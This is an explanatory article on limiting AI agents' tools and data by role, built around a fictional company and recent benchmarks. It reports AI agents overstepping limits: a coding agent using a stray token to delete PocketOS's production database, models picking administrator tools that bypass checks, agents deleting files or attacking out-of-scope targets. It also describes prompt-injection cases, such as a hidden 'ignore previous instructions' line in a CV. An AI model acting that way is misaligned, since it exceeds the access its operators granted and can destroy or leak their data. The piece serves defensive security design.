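# Limiting which tools and data an AI agent can reach by role

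## What it means to limit an agent by role

Limiting an AI agent by role means giving it only the tools and data that its function in an organisation requires, and having software outside the agent refuse every other request. For example, an agent that answers questions about contracts can search the contracts but cannot start cloud servers or send email. The practice is an application of access control, the part of computer security that determines who may do what to which data. Most of its ideas were developed between 1975 and 1992, with clerks, doctors and ordinary programs in mind. An agent differs from all of these because it chooses its next step based on text, some of which strangers may have written.

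### Agents, tools and data stores

An agent is a language model that runs in a loop and can use tools. Each tool is a function with a name, a short description and some parameters. The model receives a task and the list of tools, then produces text that names one tool and fills in its parameters. Ordinary software reads that text, calls the tool and adds the result to the model's next input. The loop repeats until the model produces an answer instead of a tool call. The model never accesses a database or server directly. Another program carries out every action, and that program is a natural place to check whether the action is allowed. A common standard, the Model Context Protocol (MCP), lets agents connect to servers that offer tools, so adding a tool often only requires changing a setting.

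Many tools read from a data store, such as a database, a file store or an index of documents. Agents usually search documents through a retriever, a component that finds passages related to a question and returns them to the model. Retrievers often use a vector index, which holds a numerical representation of each passage so that the search can match meaning as well as exact words. Unless someone has restricted it, a retriever returns whatever matches, and it searches the same index for a question about the chief executive's pay as for one about holiday policy.

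A permission is the right to perform one operation on one resource. An agent's permissions are attached to its account, much as an employee's are attached to their login.

### The confused deputy

Prompt injection occurs when an agent treats text in the material it is reading as an instruction and follows it. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a 2025 post by David C for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, gives the example of a recruiter's system that asks a model to score CVs. One candidate hides a line in his CV telling the model to ignore its previous instructions and approve him for interview. Programmers learned to stop SQL injection by having the database keep commands and data apart. A language model can't enforce that separation because it only predicts the next piece of text from all the text before it. For this reason, David C thinks prompt injection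 may never have a complete fix.

In the recruiter's case, the damage is one undeserved interview. But suppose the same agent can also look up staff records and send email, neither of which the candidate has permission to do. A hidden line can now get the agent to send the salary list to an outside address, because the agent's permissions cover both actions and the systems behind the tools receive a valid request from a valid account. The agent has become a confused deputy, a program induced to use its legitimate authority for someone who lacks that authority.

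The term comes from Norm Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* (1988), which describes an accident at the timesharing company Tymshare. Hardy calls the story "nearly true". Customers could run a compiler, a program that translates source code, and name a file to receive its debugging output. The compiler also kept usage statistics in its home directory, so Tymshare's staff had given it permission to write there. The company's billing file was in the same directory. A user learned the billing file's name and gave it as the destination for debugging output. Because the compiler had permission to write in that directory, the operating system let it overwrite the billing data.

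Hardy blamed the fault on the compiler having authority from two sources, the user who invoked it and its own licence, with no way to state which one it was using for a given write. He found the obvious patches inadequate. The compiler could refuse file names in other directories, but users had good reasons to send output there. It could refuse the name of the billing file, but other files were sensitive too, and somebody would have to update the list of forbidden names whenever a new one appeared. David C makes a similar complaint about filters that look for known bad phrases in an agent's input, since an attacker can keep rewording them.

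Hardy's remedy was the capability, an unforgeable reference that identifies a file and authorises its use, so a user who tells a program where to write also gives it the right to write there. This worked because the compiler had separate code for statistics and debugging, and a programmer could attach the proper authority to each. When a model receives its instructions and the text it reads in one stream, the programmer has no such separate parts to attach authority to. David C therefore calls language models "inherently confusable" and advises designers to reduce the impact of an attack as well as its likelihood.

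*A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* states the condition in set notation. *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (2026) takes R to be the set of permitted pairs of a subject and a resource. An action on some target makes the agent a confused deputy when

(user, target) ∉ R and (agent, target) ∈ R.

In the accompanying example, which contains no hidden text, an employee asks the agent to show everyone's salary. The employee has no right to access the personnel database, but the agent does for administrative work, so it runs the query. Each half of the condition suggests a defence. The system can check the user's rights before the agent acts, or the organisation can use role limits to take the target out of the agent's reach. If (agent, target) is not in R, the condition is not met, whatever the model outputs. Role limits don't protect targets within the role, so an agent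 whose job includes access to the personnel database remains open to this kind of misuse.

### Why an honest mistake has the same bound

According to David C, the worst case of prompt injection is whatever an attacker could do with direct access to the agent's tools. An agent that goes wrong without an attacker has the same tools, so its worst case is the same.

In April 2026, a coding agent deleted the production database of PocketOS, whose software car-rental firms use for bookings. Information Age's *Gone in 9 seconds* and Financial Express' *AI Agent just destroyed our production data and confessed in writing* both relate the account of PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane. The agent, built on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, was doing a routine task in the company's staging environment, a copy of the system that developers use for testing. It ran into a credential mismatch, looked for another access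 token and found one in an unrelated file. PocketOS had created that token to add and remove web domains. According to Crane, the hosting provider's tokens authorized every operation in its interface, including deleting storage volumes, and the provider gave no warning of this. The agent issued a delete call, which required no confirmation, and within nine seconds the database and the backups on the same volume were gone. OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026), an entry in its incident monitor, records a 30-hour outage. Crane later confirmed that the data had been recovered.

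This account comes only from Crane, who was arguing that his suppliers were to blame. The agent's written "confession", which the press quoted at length, is weak evidence of what caused the call, because the model wrote it afterwards on request. But the agent's instructions did include rules against destructive actions, and they did not stop it. If the token had worked only for domains, the same wrong guess would have produced an error message.

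*LLM agents security duality* (2026), a survey of the field, describes how tool access can amplify a small instruction-level deviation into a data leak or a transaction, and how permissions that are broader or last longer than the task requires make this worse. One measure of this risk is the blast radius, the share of high-risk tools an attacker could use after taking over an agent at a single point.

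### From least privilege to roles

The rule that a program should hold only the permissions its job needs is much older than AI agents. Saltzer and Schroeder named it least privilege in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975), where it is one of eight design principles. They favored it mainly because it limits the damage from accident or error, but also because it leaves fewer programs to audit when someone misuses a privilege. Another of the eight, fail-safe defaults, holds that a system should deny access unless stated conditions permit it. If the designer forgets a case, the system refuses access and users notice quickly, whereas a system that allowed access by default would have a security hole that nobody notices.

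Saltzer and Schroeder also give an example that comes close to a role, in which a person's job determines both what he can do and which data he can use. An airline's reservation agent may make and cancel bookings for people whose names he can supply. A boarding agent may also print the passenger list, but only for the flights he is responsible for. The airline withholds the list from reservation staff so that a police request for it goes to the right level of management.

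Another idea came from commercial practice. In April 1987 David Clark of MIT and David Wilson of the accountancy firm Ernst & Whinney presented a paper arguing that computer security had served the military's interest in secrecy and neglected what businesses mostly need, which is to prevent improper changes to their books. NIST's *Report of the Invitational Workshop on Integrity Policy in Computer Information Systems*, from a meeting held that October, summarises their policy as resting on separation of duties, well-formed transactions and an audit trail. Separation of duty means that no one party may hold, or use together, certain combinations of permissions. In the standard example, whoever initiates a payment should not also authorise it. A well-formed transaction changes data only through an approved procedure, so a clerk posts a deposit and never edits the ledger directly.

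Ferraiolo and Kuhn (1992), of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), combined these pieces into a general model in *Role-Based Access Controls*. Many operating systems let users who had access to a file pass that access on. Ferraiolo and Kuhn observed that staff in most organisations do not own the data they work with, so it makes little sense to let them do this. A doctor, for example, may prescribe medicine but may not give a nurse the power to prescribe. In their model, permissions belong to roles, an administrator assigns people to roles, and those people cannot pass their permissions on.

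They define a role as a set of transactions, and a transaction as a program (or part of one) plus the data items that go with it. "Read savings file" is a transaction because it ties the operation to particular data, but "read" alone is not.

They then give three rules. In these rules, AR(s) is the role subject s is currently using, RA(s) is the set of roles s may take on, TA(r) is the set of transactions role r allows, and exec(s, t) means that s can execute transaction t.

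1. Role assignment: exec(s, t) ⇒ AR(s) ≠ ∅. A subject without an active role can execute nothing.
2. Role authorization: AR(s) ⊆ RA(s). A subject can be active only in roles that it may take on.
3. Transaction authorization: exec(s, t) ⇒ t ∈ TA(AR(s)). A subject can execute a transaction only if its active role allows it.

For an agent, the first rule means that starting without a role gives it no tools, instead of the default set it might otherwise get. Under the second rule, text telling the agent it is now an administrator does not make it one, because RA(s) is a record outside the model. The third rule is the check on each call.

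Holding the right role is necessary for a transaction but does not guarantee it, so further conditions can apply. NIST's question-and-answer page *Role Based Access Control* discusses a doctor who must also be a patient's attending doctor to open that patient's chart. Similarly, an agent's role might allow it to read customer records, while a further condition limits it to the customer whose query is open. The role-based access control model became a US industry standard in 2004, after it was merged with a later framework.

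### Why transactions suit agents better than read and write

Ferraiolo and Kuhn use the example of two bank employees to argue for transactions. A teller who enters a deposit needs read and write access to certain fields of the savings file and to a log. An accounting supervisor who corrects an entry needs exactly the same access. A system that records only reads and writes cannot distinguish the two jobs, although the bank wants to.

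The difficulty is greater with agents. A tool that returns one customer's record and a tool that exports the whole customer table both need read access to that table. Describing an email as a write to a mail server omits the one fact a security officer would care about, that data can leave the company that way. Starting a cloud job is a write to a queue, but it also spends money. Transactions preserve these distinctions. They also match how an agent acts, since a tool call is already a named program with some data attached. *Capability Minimization as a Safety Primitive* (2026) goes as far as treating the set of tools an agent can see as its standing authority.

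The 1992 model doesn't fit all agent tools. In that model the designers fix the data when they write the program, so a deposit touches the savings file whatever the teller types. Many agent tools instead take the name of the table as a parameter, which the language model fills in. A generic record-reading tool is therefore no more tied to particular data than the bare "read" that Ferraiolo and Kuhn excluded. They also described an alternative, in which a transaction means the program alone and a fourth rule checks whether the role may use that program on that object in that mode. They doubted that the extra check was worth its overhead where the programs were already certified and trusted. For agents the check is probably worth the overhead, because an injected sentence may have influenced the choice of table. A company can build narrower tools or check the parameters of every call. Either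 way, it grants access by transaction type, meaning a kind of operation together with the data it may touch.

Some researchers would measure least privilege against the task rather than the role. Ji and Wu (2026), in *Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems*, count as privilege escalation any agent action that exceeds what the user's intended task requires. By that standard, a search agent that can read all customer documents has too much access whenever the question concerns one customer. The objection is fair, but a role has the advantage that an administrator can write it down in advance. The needs of a particular task have to be identified some other way, and if a model infers them from text, injected text may affect the inference.

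### Registered roles for agents

*Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025), a paper from Google DeepMind, argues that artificial general intelligence, a system able to do any task that people routinely do, may first emerge from many limited agents that pass work to one another. For example, to produce a financial report, one agent coordinates, a second searches for news and company filings, a third extracts the figures, and a fourth runs code on them. No single agent could have produced the report alone. Safety would then depend heavily on the rules under which agents deal with each other. The paper proposes many such rules for a controlled market of agents, including applying roles directly to agents.

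One proposal is that each agent registers its roles, such as "data analyst" or "code executor". The market's infrastructure ties each role to the interfaces the agent may call and the database tables or vector indices it may query. This closely resembles the 1992 transaction, which pairs a program with data, and extends it to the indices that retrievers search. The paper also proposes compartments, so that an agent in the code-execution part of the market could not directly call one in the data-access part and would have to go through a slow, monitored gateway.

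The role proposal is a single paragraph in a broad framework, with no implementation or test. The authors say the framework concerns future large networks more than today's systems. The proposal also addresses a harder problem than most companies have, because agents in the market belong to different owners, so a registered role needs a cryptographic identity and a verified legal owner. A company that runs its own agents can assign the roles itself, much as Ferraiolo and Kuhn's bank does.

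### A worked example

Larkmoor is a fictional company that forecasts stock levels for retailers. It keeps customers' contracts and sales figures, rents cloud machines to run its forecasts, sends each customer a weekly report, and follows public news that might affect demand. Its staff have built twelve tools.

| Tool | What one call does |
|---|---|
| search_documents | Searches contracts, reports and internal notes and returns passages |
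| read_record | Returns one record from a database table |
| export_table | Copies a whole table to a file |
| start_job | Starts a computation on rented cloud machines |
| stop_job | Ends a running job |
| read_job_status | Returns the state of a job |
| delete_volume | Deletes a cloud storage volume and everything on it |
| create_ticket | Opens a ticket in the company's task tracker |
| send_email | Sends a message to any address |
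| fetch_web_page | Returns the text of a public web page |
| read_secret | Returns a stored password or key |
| grant_role | Adds a role to an account |

At first, one agent holds all twelve tools. This is convenient because there is one account to manage and staff can ask for anything in one place. But if the agent uses fetch_web_page to read a news page with a line of hidden text, that text can lead it to call export_table and then send_email, and all three calls are within its permissions. Even without an attacker, the agent could respond to a failed forecast by deleting the wrong volume. The last two tools in the table are more dangerous than they look because they can extend the agent's access. With read_secret, it can obtain credentials that reach well beyond the other eleven tools, as the domain token did at PocketOS. With grant_role, it can enlarge its own RA(s), after which the second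 of the three rules no longer restrains it.

Larkmoor plans to replace this agent with four. A search agent will answer staff questions from documents and records, a compute agent will start and monitor the forecasting jobs, a reporting agent will write up results and send them out, and a web agent will read public pages. The company has already decided that the compute agent may not retrieve data, whether by searching documents, reading records or exporting tables. But forecasts need sales figures, so the jobs will have to use data that the agent starting them cannot read.

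## Listing what each agent can reach and the damage it could do

Before dividing the work, Larkmoor needs to know everything its single agent can reach today, which is more than its twelve tools. At PocketOS, the agent did its damage with a token from an unrelated file, and a list of the agent's tools would not have shown that token. A full inventory covers the tools, the arguments each one accepts, the data stores behind them, any credentials (keys, tokens and passwords) in files or environment variables, the network routes open to the agent's machine, and the permissions of the machine identity (the account the agent runs under).

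### Taking the inventory

The tools are the easiest to list because an MCP server declares each tool it offers, including the type of every parameter. Larkmoor can connect to each server under the agent's own account and save the declarations it returns. This is more reliable than reading the documentation, since a server's next update may add a tool that nobody at Larkmoor chose.

For each argument the model fills in, the company records which values the tool accepts. The accepted values can matter more than the choice of tool. As built, send_email accepts any address. A version that accepted only addresses from the customer list would have the same name but could reach far fewer people. The read_record tool takes a table name as an argument, so its single entry in the list of tools covers both delivery dates and salaries.

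Larkmoor lists the data stores each tool can read or write, roughly how many records they hold and whose records they are. The search tool uses one index for contracts, reports and internal notes, so an agent that can search one of these can search all three.

Credentials are harder to list, because often nobody meant the agent to have them. According to *Overeager Coding Agents* (Qu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a coding agent can pick them up by reading environment variables, the system keychain, SSH keys, configuration files and stored cloud credentials, or by scanning the command history. Larkmoor's agent has no shell and no general file-reading tool, which rules out most of these. But if an employee once pasted a database password into an internal note, search_documents will return the note with the password in it. For each credential it finds, the company should record what the receiving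 system lets the holder do, which may be far more than the credential's creator intended, as at PocketOS.

Network routes are the hosts the agent's machine can connect to. Even a tool that only reads can send data out this way. For example, the agent could call fetch_web_page with a URL that ends in a customer's name, and whoever runs the site would receive that name.

Larkmoor compares the machine identity's database and cloud permissions with those the twelve tools use. The agent can use any extra permissions as soon as someone adds a tool that relies on them. The jobs that start_job launches may run under another account with wider permissions, so Larkmoor lists that account too.

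*Permission Denied* (2026), which describes a way to test coding agents under operating-system restrictions, sorts those restrictions along three axes: outgoing network connections, the part of the file system a process can use, and the privileges it runs with. Each axis can be open, restricted or locked, and each corresponds to controls in NIST's SP 800-53, a standard catalogue of security measures. The axes apply to every process in the agent's environment, so checking each one can reveal access that no tool declaration mentions.

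The results go into a table with a row for each tool and a column for each agent. Before the split, the table has only one agent column, with a mark in every row. Here is the same table for the four planned agents.

| Tool | What the model fills in | High risk | Search | Compute | Reporting | Web |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| search_documents | query | | yes | | | |
| read_record | table, record number | | yes | | | |
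| export_table | table, file name | yes | | | | |
| start_job | program, number of machines | yes | | yes | | |
| stop_job | job number | | | yes | | |
| read_job_status | job number | | | yes | | |
| delete_volume | volume number | yes | | | | |
| create_ticket | title, text | | | | yes | |
| send_email | address, text, attachment | yes | | | yes | |
| fetch_web_page | web address | | | | | yes |
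| read_secret | name of the secret | yes | | | | |
| grant_role | account, role | yes | | | | |

### Which tool's output feeds another

The table shows which tools an agent holds but not how it might combine them. Larkmoor shows this with a graph that has a point for each tool and an arrow from one tool to another when the first tool's output can serve as an argument of the second. Luo, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *PRISM*, use two rules to draw the arrows. The first draws an arrow from tool A to tool B if, according to their published declarations, A returns a field of the same type as a parameter that B requires. The second draws an arrow if, in records of real runs where the agent had every tool, a string from A's output repeatedly appears in the input of later calls to B. The second rule catches credentials that pass between tools without appearing in any declaration.

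In Larkmoor's case, start_job returns a job number, which both stop_job and read_job_status need. export_table returns a file name, and send_email accepts a file as an attachment, so an arrow between them shows how a whole table can leave the company. search_documents and fetch_web_page both return text, and most of the twelve tools accept text of some kind, so under the type rule arrows run from these two to nearly every other tool.

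Some of those arrows make no practical sense, and the graph is also missing some real ones. Luo and colleagues tested it on 200 random combinations of a tool set and a starting tool. The predicted set covered 93.8% of the tools the agent reached and included 0.7 tools too many on average. In all seven missed cases they found, a credential had passed from one tool to another through ordinary prose, which neither rule detects.

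### Calculating the blast radius

Luo and colleagues also supply a formula for the blast radius:

BR(m, e) = |Reach(e, m) ∩ H| / |H|

Here m is a mask, a list with a 1 for each tool the agent may call and a 0 for each tool it may not. The entry tool e brings in the attacker's text, such as fetch_web_page when the text is on a web page. Reach(e, m) is the set of tools the attacker can get to from e by following the graph's arrows, passing only through tools with a 1 in the mask. H is the set of high-risk tools. The sign ∩ gives the tools in both sets, and the vertical bars count the members of a set. The result lies between 0, when the attacker can reach no high-risk tool, and 1, when the attacker can reach all of them. An attacker will use whichever entry tool works best, so Luo and colleagues score a mask by the e that gives the highest result.

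Larkmoor makes the calculation simpler and stricter by assuming that a hijacked agent can call every tool it holds. Reach(e, m) is then the set of all tools with a 1 in the mask, whichever tool the injected text came through. This is reasonable because injected text can supply a tool's arguments. For example, if a hidden line includes an email address, the agent doesn't need another tool to find one. The assumption also covers the seven cases that the graph missed.

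Next the company has to choose H. Luo and colleagues define it as the tools that cause irreversible effects or let data out. Larkmoor puts six tools in it: export_table, start_job (because nobody refunds the machine time), delete_volume, send_email, read_secret and grant_role. The scores are then:

- One agent with all twelve tools holds all six members of H, so it scores 6/6, or 100%.
- The search agent holds search_documents and read_record, neither of which is in H. It scores 0/6.
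- The compute agent holds start_job, stop_job and read_job_status. Only start_job is in H, so it scores 1/6, about 17%.
- The reporting agent holds create_ticket and send_email. Only send_email is in H, which again gives 1/6.
- The web agent holds fetch_web_page and scores 0/6.

No agent will have access to export_table, delete_volume, read_secret or grant_role. Staff, or ordinary programs without a language model, will do that work.

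Most of the improvement comes from removing these four tools. If Larkmoor had removed them but kept a single agent, the score would have dropped from 6/6 to 2/6. Dividing the remaining eight tools among four agents lowers the worst score from 2/6 to 1/6. Even an attacker who hijacked all four agents would reach only two of the six high-risk tools.

### What the score leaves out

The blast radius counts tools, not the records an attacker could expose or the money an attacker could spend. The search agent scores zero although it can read any record in any table, one at a time. A call to start_job might rent one machine for an hour or a thousand machines for a week, and the score is 1/6 in both cases. All six tools in H count equally, although grant_role could give access to most of the others. Larkmoor should therefore also write beside each tool in the inventory the worst that a single call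 can do: how many records it can return, how much it can spend, and whether anyone can undo it. Limiting an argument, such as the number of machines, often reduces the possible damage without changing the blast radius.

The score also depends on who draws up H. For two of their three test sets, Luo and colleagues had annotators sort tools into reading, writing, sending out and executing, and counted everything except reading as high risk. Under that rule, create_ticket and stop_job would join Larkmoor's set, and read_secret would drop out because fetching a password counts as reading. H would have seven members, and the compute and reporting agents would each score 2/7 instead of 1/6 with the same tools. Scores are comparable only when H is the same. The password example is a reason not to choose the members of H by category.

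The score also misses risky combinations of tools. Neither search_documents nor read_record is in H, but together with send_email they can be used to leak a contract. In the comparison above, the single agent with eight tools has that combination and none of the four separate agents does, so the difference in risk is larger than the scores of 2/6 and 1/6 suggest. However, the separate agents may still pass text to one another, which scoring each agent alone does not account for.

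The score also doesn't account for when an agent holds each tool. *CreepScope* (2026) points out that an agent with only the tools its task needs may still have some of them before their first use and after their last. The reporting agent sends customer reports once a week, and if it keeps send_email on the other days, an injected instruction can make it use the tool then too. *CreepScope* therefore measures what an agent can reach at each step of a task.

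### Whether agents use spare access when nobody attacks

All of this assumes that something has gone wrong. Even when nobody is attacking, leaving the search agent with export_table in case it is ever useful could still cause harm. The risk depends on how agents choose between a narrow tool and a powerful one when either would do.

Yang, Bu and colleagues (2026), in *When Lower Privileges Suffice*, built a test called ToolPrivBench. It has 544 simulated tasks in eight fields, including databases, healthcare and cloud infrastructure. For each task, the model gets three low-privilege tools and three with high privilege, such as administrator rights or the ability to bypass an approval step. Any one of the six tools is meant to be enough to complete the task. Two language models checked this, and human reviewers then discarded tasks where a low-privilege tool couldn't complete the task or the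 difference in privilege was unclear.

The simulation also makes the first call to each low-privilege tool fail with a temporary error unrelated to permissions, such as a brief service outage. A second call to the same tool succeeds. The high-privilege tools work on the first call. The model has five turns. Yang and colleagues count a run as over-privileged if the model uses a high-privilege tool before it has tried every low-privilege one.

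Six of the eleven models tested did this in more than 30% of tasks. Qwen3-8B, a small open model, did it most often, at 64.9%. Claude 4.6 Sonnet, GPT-5.2 and GLM-5 stayed below 10%. In one typical run, another small model, Qwen3-4B, had to enrol a student in a biology course. It called the adviser's enrolment tool, which returned an error and a request to try again. It then switched to an administrator's tool that forces the entry and skips all checks, although two other ordinary enrolment tools were available.

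Failures like this account for much of the problem. GPT-5.2 overstepped in 53 tasks. It picked a high-privilege tool straight away in only 5 of them, after trying one low-privilege tool in 13, and after trying two in 35. Several models had their highest rates of overstepping in infrastructure tasks, where DeepSeek-v3.2, for instance, reached 46.4%. Yang and colleagues suggest that in troubleshooting, models treat powerful operations as a legitimate response to failure. That should worry Larkmoor, whose compute agent will spend much of its time dealing with failed jobs.

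General safety training did not reliably reduce over-privileged choices. Yang and colleagues applied AgentAlign, a method that trains agents to refuse harmful requests, to two small models. Qwen2.5-7B's harm score fell from 41.9% to 6.7%, but its rate of over-privileged choices rose from 50.4% to 60.7%. The other model's rate fell slightly. Training aimed directly at tool privilege worked better, lowering Qwen3-8B's rate to 27.0%. It is less clear how well such training carries over. *Task-Conditioned Least-Privilege Learning for Executable Terminal and MCP Agents* (2026) reports results for a model trained for least privilege in a different environment. Its rate on ToolPrivBench was 45.2% before training and 45.0% after. The rate fell noticeably, to 37.9%, only when the prompt also included an explanation of the principle.

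### Telling the agent how powerful each tool is

A model might choose an over-privileged tool because the descriptions don't show how much privilege each tool has. Parkinson, Vallati and colleagues (2026), in *Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?*, tested this by rerunning all 544 tasks on eight models under five conditions: no addition; an instruction to prefer the least privilege and retry at the same level; a short label in each tool's description giving its class (read, write or administer) and a cost from 1 to 10; both the instruction and the label; and a control label of the same form that gave only the tool's response time.

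Parkinson and colleagues also found a weakness in the original measure. ToolPrivBench does not count a model as over-privileged if it tries each low-privilege tool once, gets three errors and then uses a high-privilege tool, because the model has no untried alternative left. Yet each of those low-privilege tools would have worked on a second call. The researchers therefore also counted any use of a high-privilege tool, which gave much higher rates. With no addition, Kimi K2.5 was over-privileged in 18.0% of tasks by the original measure, but it used a high-privilege tool at some point in 87.3%.

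The table gives their results as percentages of tasks. "Early" is the original measure, "any" means the model called a high-privilege tool at any point, and "safe" means it completed the task without calling one. "Both" is the condition with the instruction and the label.

| Model | Early, no addition | Any, no addition | Any, both | Safe, no addition | Safe, both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 56.6 | 70.4 | 63.4 | 6.4 | 12.7 |
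| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 63.4 | 87.7 | 67.5 | 11.8 | 31.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 12.9 | 12.9 | 2.0 | 69.1 | 51.8 |
| DeepSeek-v3.2 | 18.6 | 62.9 | 51.3 | 3.9 | 30.7 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 18.0 | 87.3 | 57.0 | 5.5 | 30.7 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 38.4 | 77.2 | 39.3 | 18.8 | 51.1 |
| GPT-5.2 | 5.7 | 16.0 | 2.4 | 50.9 | 65.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1.5 | 7.9 | 3.3 | 11.9 | 20.0 |

The privilege label alone lowered early use of high-privilege tools on seven of the eight models, by as much as 19.3 percentage points on Qwen3.5-397B. The response-time label did not measurably lower it on any model, so the effect came from the information about privilege. But for most models the privilege label mainly delayed high-privilege calls. On Qwen3.5-397B, high-privilege use after trying all three low-privilege tools rose by 15.1 points. In a task to publish an article, with neither the label nor the instruction, that model got one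 error and then called a high-privilege tool. With the label alone, it tried all three low-privilege tools, got three errors and called the same high-privilege tool. It retried the first tool, which worked, only when it had both the label and the instruction.

Low figures in the table are not always a good sign. Claude Sonnet 4.6 usually tried the three low-privilege tools once each, then stopped and reported the failure, so it completed only 19.9% of tasks with no addition. That is safe, but it doesn't help a company that needs its report sent. Llama-3.1-8B often called tools that did not exist. Its rate of 12.9% is far below the 55.9% that Yang and colleagues found for a model of the same name, and Parkinson and colleagues offer no firm explanation beyond differences in how the two teams ran the models.

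The labels in the experiment perfectly separated the high-privilege tools from the others in every task, but labels in a real company may not. Still, five of the eight models safely completed fewer than a third of tasks in the best condition. Parkinson and colleagues conclude that labels are easy to add, but that a deployment still needs enforcement outside the model.

### Written limits without enforcement

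Many agent systems give the model skills, documents that describe a kind of task, its limits and the tools it normally uses. A skill is close to a role that exists only as text. In *FORTIS*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested whether models keep to such limits in email, online shopping and file management. They gave every skill and tool a privilege level from 0 to 4, which the model could not see.

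The test has two stages. In one, the model reads each of 600 requests and chooses among twenty skills, and the right answer is the least privileged skill that can do the job. In the other, which has 1,543 requests, the model receives a skill with its full document and names the tools it would use from the complete list, which includes tools beyond the skill's limits. A model fails if it chooses more access than the job needs or gives no usable answer.

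The ten models' failure rates ranged from 35.5% (Claude Opus 4.7) to 52.7% (GPT-5.4) when choosing skills, and from 45.2% (Qwen 3.6-Max) to 66.6% (GPT-5.4) when choosing tools. GPT-5.5 failed on 51.2% of the skill requests and 62.5% of the tool requests. The wording of the request made a large difference. Models failed at choosing skills between 3.3% and 16.7% of the time when the request spelled out the authority needed. They failed at choosing tools between 75.0% and 97.8% of the time when a broader tool was more convenient because it needed fewer arguments.

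These rates are probably higher than a company would see. In the tool stage, Li and colleagues count an answer as over-privileged if it contains any tool outside the minimum set, even one with no more privilege than the rest. The models also only named tools and never had to run them. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had a rate below 10% in ToolPrivBench but an over-privilege rate of 56.0% in the tool stage of FORTIS, so Larkmoor can't put either figure into its inventory as a fixed property of the model. Even so, the document in FORTIS stated the limits in plain language, and the models regularly exceeded them. Li and colleagues infer that software has to check each call, because a model treats a written limit as advice.

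### Real tools and newer models

ToolPrivBench and FORTIS both use simulated tools. Testing with real services takes more work. *Evaluating Privilege Usage of Agents with Real-World Tools* (2026) describes a test system that connects agents to real MCP servers, including one for Alibaba's cloud, and notes that someone still has to set up the cloud services and data behind them.

Qu and colleagues gave four coding products real shell and file tools in isolated environments. They made 500 harmless requests, such as tidying a folder, and recorded whether the agent did anything outside the request. In one folder, an old configuration file held the only copy of the production passwords, and three of the four products deleted it along with the unneeded files. Across products and models, agents overstepped in 0.2% to 27.7% of runs. In a sample, human reviewers agreed with about three quarters of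 the violations that the automatic check had flagged, so the true rates may be somewhat lower.

The software around the model affected how often agents overstepped more than the model did. Claude Sonnet 4.6 overstepped in 27.7% of runs inside Claude Code and in 1.1% inside OpenHands, which asks before it continues. Stating clearly what the user had authorised also reduced overstepping. In a smaller set of 76 paired tasks, removing that statement raised one model's rate from 0% to 17.1%, although the effect shrank to 2.6 percentage points when Qu and colleagues also varied other features of the tasks.

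Newer models do better on some of these measures but are still not reliable. In *ScopeBench*, Caldwell, Harley and colleagues (2026) gave eight models security-testing tasks that the models could finish only by going outside the stated scope. The models stayed within scope in 34.4% to 86.7% of runs, with Claude Opus 4.8 scoring 35.6 percentage points higher than Claude Sonnet 4.6. Violations should be rarer in normal work, because an ordinary task usually has a permitted way to finish. *Evaluating Whether GPT-6 Astra Performs Unsanctioned Supply-Chain Attacks* (2026) reports that the model attacked out-of-scope targets much less often, but still sometimes, after the testers added a line ruling out everything not listed as in scope.

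## Dividing the work so that dangerous combinations never meet in one agent

Some tools, such as search_documents and send_email, are dangerous mainly in combination, and the blast radius does not show which ones. To prevent such combinations, Larkmoor has to describe its work in units smaller than a tool and decide which of them no agent may hold together.

### Cutting by operation, resource and direction

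A transaction type pairs an operation with the data it may touch, so the first two ways to divide the work are by operation and by resource. The operation can be to read, write, export or administer (change who has access). The resource can be one data store, one project or one customer. In guidance from July 2026, Microsoft recommends setting boundaries on the resource, such as a workspace or site; the data within it, such as a collection or a sensitivity label; and the operation.

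The third way to divide tools is by direction, meaning what text a call brings in and where it can send data. *Agent-Sentry* (2026), which deals with agents built for one use, separates tools that retrieve data from tools that act, then divides retrieval into trusted and untrusted. In an email program, fetching the user's contacts is trusted because the program manages that list itself, while fetching messages is untrusted because outsiders may have written them. Both calls read from the same account, so a role defined only by operation and resource could easily treat them alike.

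Here are six of Larkmoor's transaction types, cut all three ways.

| Transaction type | Operation | Resource | Who wrote the incoming text | Where data can go |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search contracts | read | contracts | staff and customers | the employee who asked |
| Search internal notes | read | notes | staff | the employee who asked |
| Read a sales record | read | one customer's sales | Larkmoor's programs | the employee who asked |
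| Fetch a news page | read | public web | anyone | the site's owner |
| Start a forecast | write | forecasting project | Larkmoor's programs | rented machines |
| Send a weekly report | write | one customer's report | nobody | that customer |

Some of these types are narrower than the tools Larkmoor has built, so the company would have to split search_documents and restrict the addresses that send_email accepts.

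Microsoft advises building roles around the smallest meaningful unit of work, such as creating a draft ticket, instead of around teams or the organisation chart. It also advises keeping evidence gathering separate from remediation, with different roles or tools for reading and writing. According to Microsoft, the two usually get mixed after a team gives an agent a broad reader role because the first use only involves reading. Later the team wants the agent to fix the problems it finds, so it grants broader access than necessary and moves on.

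A third piece of advice is to review an agent's permissions together. Microsoft describes an agent that can use a company's email, documents, support tickets and source code. Each connection may seem harmless on its own, yet the agent can combine data from all four and do things that nobody approved as a whole. Microsoft gives no measurements to support any of this, but the last point makes sense because a review that approves permissions one by one can't catch a problem that exists only when an agent holds several.

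### Separation of duty as a formula

Separation of duty turns the aggregate check into something a program can calculate. An administrator lists a conflict set C of permissions and chooses a threshold t of at least 2. If perm(a) is the set of permissions agent a holds, the agent breaks the rule when

|perm(a) ∩ C| ≥ t.

For payments, C contains "initiate a payment" and "approve a payment" and t is 2, so no agent may hold both. *L3M* (2026), which describes a runtime for agents that extend themselves, applies the same idea to software. One agent builds a program but can't run it, and another runs it but can't change it.

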